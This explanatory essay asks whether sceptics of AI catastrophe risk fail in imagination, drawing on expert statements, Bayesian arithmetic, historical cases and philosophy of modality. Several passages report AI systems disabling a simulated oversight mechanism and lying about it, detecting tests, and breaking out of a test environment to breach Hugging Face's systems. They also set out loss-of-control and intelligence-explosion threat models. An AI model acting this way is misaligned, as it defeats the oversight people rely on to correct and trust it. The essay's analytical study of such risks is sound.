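# Failure of imagination and the weight of expert warnings about AI risk

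## The warnings, the doubts and the question between them

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) warn that the technology could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Those giving this warning include scientists whose work made today's systems possible and the heads of companies that sell them. Plenty of informed people doubt it. A sceptic, here, is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, or that the case for it is too weak to act on. A concerned expert is an AI researcher or forecaster who thinks the chance is large enough to demand action.

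People sometimes accuse sceptics about AI risk of failing to imagine how things could go wrong. They compare the sceptic to a lock designer who calls a lock safe because he can't think of a way to open it without the key. A burglar then opens it with a tool the designer never considered. If sceptics are in the designer's position, their inability to see how AI could cause harm is little evidence that it won't. But anyone can make this charge against anyone who doubts anything, so whether it is justified depends on what the concerned experts claim and what the sceptics have considered.

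### What the warnings claim

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signers say that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed.

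The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. Its comparison with nuclear war is about priority, not likelihood. A person can rank a 1% chance of extinction beside a far more probable pandemic because so much more is at stake. The press release's headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the text people signed. The organisers explain on the page hosting the statement that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they kept the statement succinct to overcome this. The brevity worked, but it also means that a signature shows little more than that the signer does not think the risk negligible.

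*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a far longer document, appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It aims to summarise research and recommends no policies. It describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

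On the first point, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time fell short. Their evidence, which ran to December 2025, included laboratory cases in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues thought nobody had enough evidence to determine whether such behaviour would grow into a real loss of control. They reported that some experts found outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others found them implausible. They thought the risk deserved attention because its likelihood was uncertain and its severity potentially extreme, but they did not forecast that it would happen.

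Part of that evidence was soon out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so people did regain control. Within days, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two chief scientists, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

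The commentator thezvi reprinted the short letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Its signers write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities running ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, in case one is ever needed. They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not mention extinction.

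This modest request attracted people who disagree about nearly everything else. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote of a "deadly race" that humanity must coordinate to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, complained that the wording was too soft. The letter opens by remarking that a better future "is not guaranteed", which in his view hides a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. He has a point, because a reader can't tell from the signatures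 how much Gao and Sawyer differ.

The most detailed argument came in September 2026, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. By an intelligence explosion they mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, which amounts to a larger and faster research staff. That staff produces better systems, which enlarge the staff again.

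Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this as *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as it stays above 1. Central estimates from historical data in three subfields of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

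Chan and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions matter. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Their confidence also drops with each step of the argument. They write that "we should expect" much more automation of AI research over the next few years, but they describe an explosion only as possible, based on preliminary and partly mixed evidence. They mention extinction only as an extreme among the outcomes to which a loss of control "could potentially lead". They add that AI might speed up safety research as well, and they state without hedging that the stakes justify preparing now.

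The 2023 sentence, the employees' letter, the main text of the September paper and the section on loss of control by Bengio and colleagues give no probability of an AI catastrophe. Joint texts tend to be limited to what the least worried signer will accept, and individuals often go further. After a researcher who had left Anthropic warned of human extinction in September 2026, Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

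### Kinds of doubt

Sceptics disagree with the warnings in at least five ways. Some think an AI catastrophe is impossible because AI systems will never develop the abilities it would take. Others think it is improbable because a whole series of things would have to go wrong together. A third group thinks it is far off, since progress may stall for lack of data or energy long before systems become dangerous. A fourth thinks engineers will remove the danger as they go, by monitoring systems and fixing faults. A fifth thinks the evidence is too thin for anyone to say anything useful about how likely a catastrophe is.

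The last two have prominent recent defenders. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the security incidents of 2026 mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence while concrete technical dangers get too little rigorous assessment, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

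These views differ in kind as well as in strength. A person who expects no danger for a century may agree with the concerned experts about what happens after that. Khlaaf doubts that the people offering estimates have grounds for them, which is different from giving a low estimate. Informed people can also interpret similar incidents differently. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach as an illustration of how AI systems might escape the environments meant to contain them, while LeCun attributes incidents of that sort to bad engineering, which he thinks better engineering can fix.

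### Credence, odds and likelihood ratio

A little arithmetic helps locate that kind of disagreement. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. A prior is the credence they hold before seeing a given piece of evidence.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that her brakes are dangerously worn. That is her prior. She can also express it as odds, the chance for against the chance against: 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A mechanic now inspects the car and warns her that the brakes are worn. How far should she believe it? That depends on how often the mechanic gives such warnings. Say he would give one for 90 out of 100 cars with worn brakes, but also for 30 out of 100 cars with sound brakes, because he is cautious or because he wants the work. The warning is then three times as probable if the brakes are worn as it is if they are sound. This figure, 90 divided by 30,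 is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is one multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds that the brakes are worn rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. After she takes a competent person's warning seriously, the brakes are still three times as likely to be fine as worn.

If a mechanic warned every customer, his warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her credence. If the first mechanic had said nothing, his silence would also have been evidence. He stays silent for 10 in 100 cars with worn brakes and for 70 in 100 with sound ones, a ratio of 1 to 7, so her odds would fall to 1 to 63, or a credence of about 1.6%. If a second mechanic with the same habits inspected the car independently and gave the same warning, her odds would triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the second mechanic had only repeated the first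 one's notes, she should stay at 25%.

LeCun may therefore differ from Chan and colleagues in his prior, or in how much more probable he thinks a breach like the one at Hugging Face is in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that is not. People with different priors would still reach different estimates even if they agreed on the second point. If both sides accepted a likelihood ratio of 2 (an invented figure), a sceptic at 1% would move to about 2%, and a concerned expert at 30% to about 46%.

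The same arithmetic applies to the warnings themselves. Some critics dismiss the employees' letter as a product of profit-seeking or delusion, which implies a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning that people in AI companies would be about as likely to sign such a letter whether or not the danger was real. That dismissal seems too quick, because people selling a product do not usually ask the government for the means to slow it down. But the signers asked for nothing that would require a sacrifice from their employers this year, so their signatures are weaker evidence than they would be if they had.

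Several people contributed to more than one of the four documents. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chaired the February 2026 report and co-wrote the September paper. Hinton signed the statement, served as a senior adviser on the report and co-wrote the paper. Pachocki and Clark signed the employees' letter and co-wrote the paper. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, put her name to the statement, the letter and the paper. Treating the documents as independent, by multiplying in a separate likelihood ratio for each, would count some people's judgement two or three times.

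### Two questions

The accusation that sceptics lack imagination runs together two matters that need separate answers.

One question is whether disagreeing with the warnings shows a failure of imagination. A person fails in this way by giving a possibility too little weight because they never thought of it, or thought of it only in caricature. Someone who examined the possibility and rejected it has not failed in this way, even if they were wrong, so disagreement alone doesn't prove a failure of imagination. A sceptic who dismisses the warnings because he pictures a robot army from a film does have a problem of imagination. Another sceptic may have followed the loop described by Chan and colleagues step by step and concluded that shortages of computing power will stop it. If she is wrong, it is because she misjudged how much computing power research needs.

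The other question is how much the warnings should move someone whose own argument still seems good to them. The careful sceptic faces this question even when cleared of the first charge. She has checked her reasoning and found no fault, yet people who know the field at least as well have looked at much the same considerations and become alarmed. Ignoring them would treat their judgement as worthless, but to adopt their view she would have to choose whose. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies greatly. She can apply the multiplication rule once she has a likelihood ratio for the experts' alarm, but the rule does not supply one. The driver could in principle find out how often her mechanic warns people whose brakes turn out to be sound, but no one has such a record for warnings of an AI catastrophe.

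## What a failure of imagination is

Whether sceptics have failed to imagine an AI catastrophe depends on what counts as a "failure of imagination". People have used the phrase since the 1960s for several different mistakes, some of which have little to do with imagination.

### How people have used the phrase

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two kinds of bad prediction in *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), a pair of chapters in his book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, a person has the relevant facts but will not follow them to their conclusion. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke thought a failure of imagination more forgivable. In this case, a person reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact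 that is still undiscovered. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, because nobody could fetch a sample and he knew of no other way to find out. Within thirty years, astronomers were working out the composition of stars from the lines in the spectrum of their light.

In engineering, the phrase is associated with the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts in their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. In the 1998 television series *From the Earth to the Moon*, according to its IMDb page, a senator asks the astronaut Frank Borman, who sat on the board that investigated the fire, what caused it, and Borman's character answers, "A failure of imagination." That wording may be the scriptwriters'. In his testimony of 11 April 1967, printed in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space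 Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967), Borman said that astronauts had studied fire in flight and had a procedure for it, letting the oxygen out of the cabin, but that nobody had given the same thought to a test on the ground. He had not considered the test hazardous and did not believe that anyone in the test organisation or the programme office had either, which he called "the unfortunate trap through which we fell".

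The people running the test knew about each condition that made the fire possible, but they missed the combination. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, it contained a lot of flammable material, and Borman knew that the wiring had given trouble. NASA's rules made the combination easier to miss, as the board's chairman, Floyd Thompson, explained in the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident* hearing. The criteria for a hazardous test concerned certain rocket fuels, and this test used none. An earlier test of the same spacecraft had counted as hazardous only because it took place in a vacuum chamber. NASA's deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, said that six years of successful flights had "dulled" people's alertness to fire, according to TIME's *Space* coverage. Engineers had checked how the cabin's materials burned in oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, but not at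 the 16 or more used on the pad.

Thompson described the mistake to the U.S. Senate committee as "an error in judgment" about how great the risk was. This differs from Borman's diagnosis, because a person who misjudges a risk has at least considered it. The arrangements on the day fit Borman's account better. No fire, rescue or medical team stood by, and there was no procedure for a fire inside the cabin. People who had considered such a fire and thought it unlikely would probably still have wanted a fire crew nearby.

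The phrase "failure of imagination" entered politics through the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the commission's report, found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. People who have used the phrase since have not always distinguished between these. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) has a section on AI that cites testimony by Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University about a "failure of imagination" before the attacks, according to Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report*. But Buchanan went on to describe the government's inability to connect information held in different institutions. That can happen even when officials have imagined an attack, because they may not know that another agency has evidence of it.

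Philosophers worry about misjudging what is possible at all. Daniel Dennett's 1988 essay *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* discusses René Descartes, who in 1637 imagined a machine that uttered words when someone touched it. Descartes was sure that no machine could ever reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence. He knew the clockwork of his day and could see that ten thousand more gears would not make it hold a conversation. According to Dennett, neither Descartes nor his contemporaries would have bothered to wonder about a million tiny gears spinning millions of times a second. The idea contains no contradiction, and they had the concepts needed to state it, but they had "no way to take [it] seriously". Dennett thinks philosophers' sense of what is silly limits their explorations as much as logic does.

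He then asks how anyone can tell a real proof of impossibility from a mere failure of imagination. A person who has failed to picture something often feels as if they had proved that it can't exist. Philosophers usually respond with more argument, while AI researchers build the thing to see whether it works. Dennett prefers the second method because programs often surprise the people who write them, while thought experiments rarely surprise the philosophers who devise them. The method is of limited use for settling whether AI could cause human extinction. Researchers can test parts of the argument on systems they build, but nobody could learn from a full experiment that ended in extinction.

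### Five ways to doubt a danger

A person who fails in imagination gives a possibility too little weight, and the evidence of the time has to set the standard for "too little". After a disaster everybody can imagine it, and it is tempting to suppose that they could have done so before. The cause matters too, since people who underrate a danger can do so for quite different reasons:

- They never thought of it. Borman's colleagues did not ask what a cabin fire would do during a ground test.
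- They thought of it only in caricature. The chief engineer of the British post office supposedly said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. He had pictured a new way to deliver notes.
- They examined it and judged it improbable. A sceptic might write down the steps that lead to an AI catastrophe, estimate the chance of each and end up at one in a thousand.
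- They judged it improbable because they have a different theory of how AI works. Yann LeCun said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* interview of 2023 that the desire to dominate comes from humanity's evolution as a social, hierarchical species. On that theory a machine could be very intelligent without wanting to take over anything.
- They judged it probable and ignored it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and carries on as before has imagined it well enough.

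Only the people who never thought of the danger, or who caricatured it, lack imagination. Trying harder to picture it would not help the others. The sceptic with the list of steps may need better estimates, LeCun may need a better theory of what goals intelligent machines would have, and the person who puts the risk at 20% needs a reason to act.

It can be hard to tell a different theory from a lack of imagination, because people's theories affect which possibilities they consider. Descartes's theory of what mechanisms could do kept him from thinking about faster ones. One test is to ask doubters to describe the danger in terms a believer would accept, and then to say where that account goes wrong. Doubters who can do both have examined the danger, though they may still be wrong about it. Those who can only describe the plot of a film, or who have never heard of the disputed step in the argument,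 have not examined it.

### Moonshine

The physicist Ernest Rutherford is the standard example of an expert whose imagination failed. He told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, who read about it in *The Times*. By his own later account, he soon thought of a way atoms might supply power. If a neutron struck an atom and released two more neutrons, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going. In December 1942 a Chicago team that was led by Enrico Fermi and included Szilard produced such a chain reaction.

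But Rutherford had given a good reason for rejecting the route to atomic power that he had examined. Physicists of the time broke up atoms by firing particles such as protons at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. His stated argument did not cover a reaction that sustains itself once started, even though James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. If he failed to imagine something, he did so when he concluded that no other method would work either.

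In 1933 Szilard could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction. Beryllium, an early candidate, did not work. Uranium does, but nobody discovered that its atoms split until the end of 1938. Someone who heard both men in 1933 should have been less certain than Rutherford sounded, but had no good reason yet to expect atomic power within ten years.

Dennett's essay describes a similar case from the history of AI. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had written that putting everything a sensible person knows into a machine would take generations, and probably could not be done at all. Dennett replied that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat was already trying, in a project called Cyc, whose staff entered millions of everyday facts by hand. Putnam's doubts about that method have held up, since Cyc never came close to human intelligence. Machines instead acquired their vast background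 knowledge when engineers trained neural networks on text. Dennett mentions an early kind of neural network with some excitement, but admits that philosophers who hoped for such models had been unable to conceive them in detail.

Rutherford and Putnam each ruled out a method of achieving a result and were tempted to rule out the result itself. A sceptic about AI risk can make the same mistake if she shows that one AI catastrophe scenario is implausible and concludes that all of them are. Someone who accuses her of this should be able to name a scenario she left out, as Szilard could name a method Rutherford had left out.

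### What officials imagined before 9/11

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, several people in the US government had described attacks much like them. In August 1998, intelligence agencies received an uncorroborated report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A year later, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main ways Osama bin Laden's group might seize an aircraft. The 9/11 Commission writes that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined".

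The FAA's analysts had thought of a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely. They explained that al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to bargain for the release of prisoners, above all the cleric Omar Abdel Rahman, and that hijackers who kill themselves cannot bargain. Their theory of what al-Qaeda wanted was wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

Other officials did worse. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon. They dropped it early on, partly because it distracted from a rehearsal for war in Korea and partly because they found it too unrealistic. Like Descartes with the gears, they could state the idea but could not take it seriously. A presidential commission on aviation security, created in 1996 under Vice President Al Gore, consulted experts widely, but its report did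 not mention suicide hijackings. Unless its members discussed the possibility and left it out, that was a failure of imagination in the strict sense.

Even the most worried officials underestimated the scale of the September 11 attacks. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official unrelated to the novelist, had been concerned about aircraft being used as weapons since at least 1996. A week before the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, he urged the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to imagine the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans.

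Richard Clarke also told the 9/11 Commission that one more warning might have made no difference, because there were tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports, and a suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among many. Even a government that imagined every possible attack would have to decide which ones to investigate. The Commission therefore recommended that analysts not only think through how a surprise attack might be launched, but also identify the signs that would reveal it, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities.

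The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not worked out, from the enemy's side, how to attack with aircraft. If its analysts had done so, the 9/11 Commission believes, they would soon have noticed that the attackers needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. Calling all of this a failure of imagination hides what went wrong in each office. The FAA's analysts needed to question their theory of al-Qaeda's aims, and the Gore commission needed somebody to mention that aircraft could be used as weapons.

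### The charge in both directions

Sceptics about AI risk face the accusation in person as well as in print. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who works with AI's glitches, compares attending a conference on advanced AI to attending a service of somebody else's religion. He writes that "true believers create a sense that this is a limit to my own imagination", or else a gap in his knowledge or empathy. He is describing an atmosphere and doesn't quote anyone making the accusation outright, so his essay is weak evidence of how often people make it. He also thinks the people at such events are sincere and well-meaning.

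Salvaggio's answer is that only imagination limits pure speculation, so people who want to prevent harm should start by working out which harms are likely. He then makes a similar charge against the other side, arguing that talk of extinction persuades lawmakers because decades of science fiction have prepared them for it, and that the vocabulary of AI policy itself "creates limits to the imagination" by leaving out how companies use and sell these systems. He wrote in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. His picture of AI as fragile and "hopelessly stupid" would be harder to defend now, but his question about how to rank imagined harms does not depend on it.

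LeCun reversed the accusation more bluntly. He told TIME that many AI researchers, Hinton and Bengio among them, "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe". He compared the problem to jet engines, saying that anybody can think of hundreds of ways for one to blow up, but it takes real expertise to design one that doesn't. So a person who can list a hundred disasters and no remedy may lack engineering expertise. His own remedy was to build objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce an output that violated them. He thought people exaggerated how hard it is to write these objectives, since it resembles writing laws.

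Dangers do tend to be easier to think up than solutions, as the analogy with engines suggests, but the analogy gives less support to LeCun's optimism. TIME's editors noted beside his answer that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made aviation safe. Engineers could redesign the aircraft after each crash because the crash left the rest of the world intact. The comparison with laws also has a problem, because a rule that a system can't break may still have a gap that its author didn't notice. And LeCun said in the same interview that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, so he could not have tested his remedy on one.

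LeCun's charge also fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. A failure of imagination would mean that they had overlooked designs like his or knew them only in caricature, and he gave TIME no evidence of either. When the interviewer asked why they disagreed with him, he said that Hinton rates today's language models more highly than LeCun does and believes that a more intelligent entity will want to take over the world. If so, the two men have different theories of AI, and each can imagine the other's. Online critics have accused LeCun of a failure of imagination about all but a few risks, so all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award have faced the same charge.

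### Explaining a mistake before showing it

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly, instead of refuting him. To mock the habit, Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that there is no need to refute an opponent. Lewis objected that one must show that a person is wrong before explaining why he made the mistake.

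Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. Calling a sceptic unimaginative can easily become Bulverism. A failure of imagination means giving a possibility *too little* weight. Nobody can show that a sceptic has given an AI catastrophe too little weight without first showing how much it deserves, and the two sides disagree about exactly that. People who make the accusation therefore assume the conclusion it seems to support, and LeCun does the same in his version when he assumes that a workable way to make AI safe exists.

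The origin of a belief can still affect how far someone should trust it. Suppose a diner adds up a restaurant bill from memory and gets £84, and her friend remarks that she always forgets the drinks. His remark gives her a reason to be less confident in her total, though it doesn't refute it, since she may have remembered the drinks this time and he hasn't seen the bill either. The remark is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable her reasoning is. Looking at the bill would instead give her evidence about the total itself. If the friend says the same to everyone who adds up a bill, she can ignore him, because he would say it whether or not her reasoning was reliable.

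If a sceptic estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by adding up the chances of every route to it that she can think of, any route she has missed would raise her total. Any safeguard that a concerned expert has overlooked would lower his estimate. An accusation of a failure of imagination, if true, therefore gives either of them a reason to move towards the accuser's view, but it doesn't establish how far to move. If the sceptic's figure of one in a thousand rests on an incomplete list, she has less support for that figure, but no new support for 20%.

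An accuser can therefore do more by naming the missing item than by complaining about the other person's imagination. Once the friend says "you left out the second bottle of wine", the diner can check, and her habits no longer matter. When nobody can name a missing item, the accusation has to rest on the record of the person or of people who reason the same way. We would need evidence about sceptics of AI risk themselves to know whether they have such a record, since the NASA example can't show it.

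## What follows when nobody can say how the harm would happen

Concerned experts often can't name the scenario that a sceptic has missed. When pressed to say how AI would kill everyone, some answer that nobody could know that in advance and that it doesn't matter. Many sceptics can't describe a route to catastrophe either, and they take this as a reason not to worry. Both sides therefore draw conclusions about an outcome without knowing how it would come about. This can be reasonable, since anyone can predict that a kettle will boil without tracking its molecules. But that prediction rests on a general law and long experience, and the basis for either side's conclusion about AI is less clear.

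### The sceptic who draws a blank

Written out in full, the sceptic's argument is short:

1. I cannot imagine how AI would cause human extinction or take permanent control.
2. What I cannot imagine cannot happen.
3. So AI cannot do either of these things.

The argument is valid, though few sceptics would state it so baldly. A careful sceptic would say that what she can't imagine is *unlikely* to happen, and the strength of that claim depends on how well she has searched for ways it could happen. But it is easy to slide from "I can't see how it could happen" to "it can't happen", and the second premise derives from a respectable older idea.

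David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, called it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". We can form the idea of a golden mountain, he argued, so one could exist. We can't picture a mountain without a valley, so we call it impossible. Hume treated these as a single principle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* they are two, and a person could accept either without the other. The sceptic about AI risk needs the claim that whatever is inconceivable is impossible. The claim that whatever is conceivable is possible works against her, because plenty of people can imagine an AI catastrophe. But it gives them little support, since a golden mountain is possible in the same sense and nobody expects to find one.

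Hume could accept both claims because he thought that all ideas come from experience and that necessity exists in the mind, not in objects. On that view, there is no further fact about possibility that our imagination could miss. A sceptic who thinks that an AI system's abilities don't depend on what she can picture needs another reason to trust her imagination this far.

John Stuart Mill gave a reason not to trust our sense of what is conceivable. The Victorian philosopher William Whewell had argued that people can't have learned axioms from experience, because they can't conceive of an axiom being false. Mill replied that what people can conceive depends on the history of their own minds. Highly educated people had once been unable to believe that anyone lived on the far side of the Earth. Mill's best example came from Whewell, who claimed that nobody could conceive of a world in which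 chemical elements combined in anything but fixed proportions. The man who discovered that law was still alive, and chemists a couple of generations earlier would have had no trouble imagining a world without it, but Whewell had thought about it for so long that he no longer could.

Someone who has used obedient tools all her life may find it hard to conceive of a machine that works against its makers. Mill's reply applies just as well to someone who has spent fifteen years on AI takeover scenarios and can no longer conceive of a very powerful system that leaves people alone.

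### Seeing a contradiction and seeing nothing

Some judgements of impossibility survive Mill's criticism. A person who considers a triangle with five sides can see what rules it out. By contrast, a woman at a magic show who finds her own signed banknote inside a lemon can't think of any way it could have got there, yet it did, so her bafflement doesn't show that it was impossible.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo drew this distinction more exactly in 1993. In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a claim is conceivable for a person if she can imagine a world that she takes to make it true. It is inconceivable for her if she takes every world she can imagine to make it false. Many claims are neither. A sceptic would find an AI catastrophe inconceivable in this sense only if she judged that it definitely doesn't happen in any world she can imagine. But she can presumably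 imagine a world with AI systems much more capable than people and be unable to say how its history continues, including whether a catastrophe follows. She has then failed to conceive of a catastrophe, which is different from finding it inconceivable, so even a sound rule about inconceivable things would not help her.

A sceptic can sometimes rule out an outcome without examining every route to it. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding the faulty part, because energy is conserved. A constraint on AI as solid as the conservation of energy would let a sceptic dismiss scenarios she had never heard of. The usual candidates are weaker. For example, "people can always switch it off" is a claim about how people will set up and guard their computers, and they could do it differently. The argument that a shortage of computing power will stop an intelligence explosion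 is the right kind, because such a shortage would block many routes at once, but the sceptic still has to show that the shortage is severe enough.

### Judging what lies far from experience

None of this helps an expert who claims to *see* that AI will bring disaster. Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, argued in 1998 that people can reliably judge possibilities close to everyday life, such as whether a table could have stood two feet to the left, but judge remote ones poorly. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), a summary on a philosophy blog, he compared people's confidence about remote possibilities to the mistakes people made about the stars before astronomy was a science. They judged the distance of nearby objects well, so they trusted their eyes about the sky too.

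Van Inwagen's best-known example is transparent iron. Picturing a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for creating it and holds up what looks like a sheet of glass isn't enough to imagine transparent iron, because the same scene would fit a hoax. In a passage quoted in Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, van Inwagen says you would have to imagine the metal's structure in the kind of detail physicists use to explain superconductivity. Likewise, someone who pictures a newsreader announcing that machines have seized power has imagined little of the takeover itself.

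It is harder to say how much detail would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Imagining mathematicians announcing a proof is not enough, since they could be wrong or joking. But nobody could imagine the proof itself, line by line, without proving the conjecture. A sceptic who won't take a scenario seriously until it specifies every step asks for something similar, because nobody could satisfy her without working out how to carry out the catastrophe.

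Van Inwagen also warned against treating a claim as possible just because nobody has found a contradiction in it. He imagined a map that marks some islands as uninhabitable but doesn't claim to mark all of them. A sailor can trust the marks, but would be foolish to settle on an island just because it is unmarked. Similarly, when a concerned expert says "nobody has refuted my scenario," the scenario could still be impossible.

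Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen's argument explains possibility in terms of "possible worlds", whole alternative realities that may not exist at all. They argue differently for a weaker conclusion, which they think still supports his advice about method. *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* (Hawke, 2011) defends him against an earlier objection. This dispute is about whether things could have been a certain way at all, and hardly anyone denies that an AI catastrophe is possible in that sense. People argue instead about whether the systems that companies are likely to build will cause one. Van Inwagen's reasons for caution, distance from experience and missing detail, apply at least as strongly to that question, and they count against confidence in either answer.

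### Ignorance as reassurance

Some people conclude that because nobody can foresee where AI will lead, there is little need to worry about extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it. Cowen had written that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come, and that extinction from AI was "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". He wanted society to "take the plunge".

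Alexander asks what would follow if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. That would be as uncertain as a situation can get, and nobody would find the uncertainty soothing. He then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work:

- *Things rarely kill all of humanity, so the starting estimate should be very low.* Alexander replies that the estimate depends on what you compare AI with. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.
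- *Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%.* The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and Alexander could halve the danger by thinking up a hundred more stories. Nothing makes the items on such a list equally likely.
- *Nobody has proved the danger, so it counts as zero.* He compares this with the early weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. Doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had studied whether it did.

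The second comparison in the first reply is weak, since one species can evolve gradually into another without anyone being wiped out. But Alexander uses it to show that people can pick a comparison to suit the answer they want, and his own estimate doesn't rely on it.

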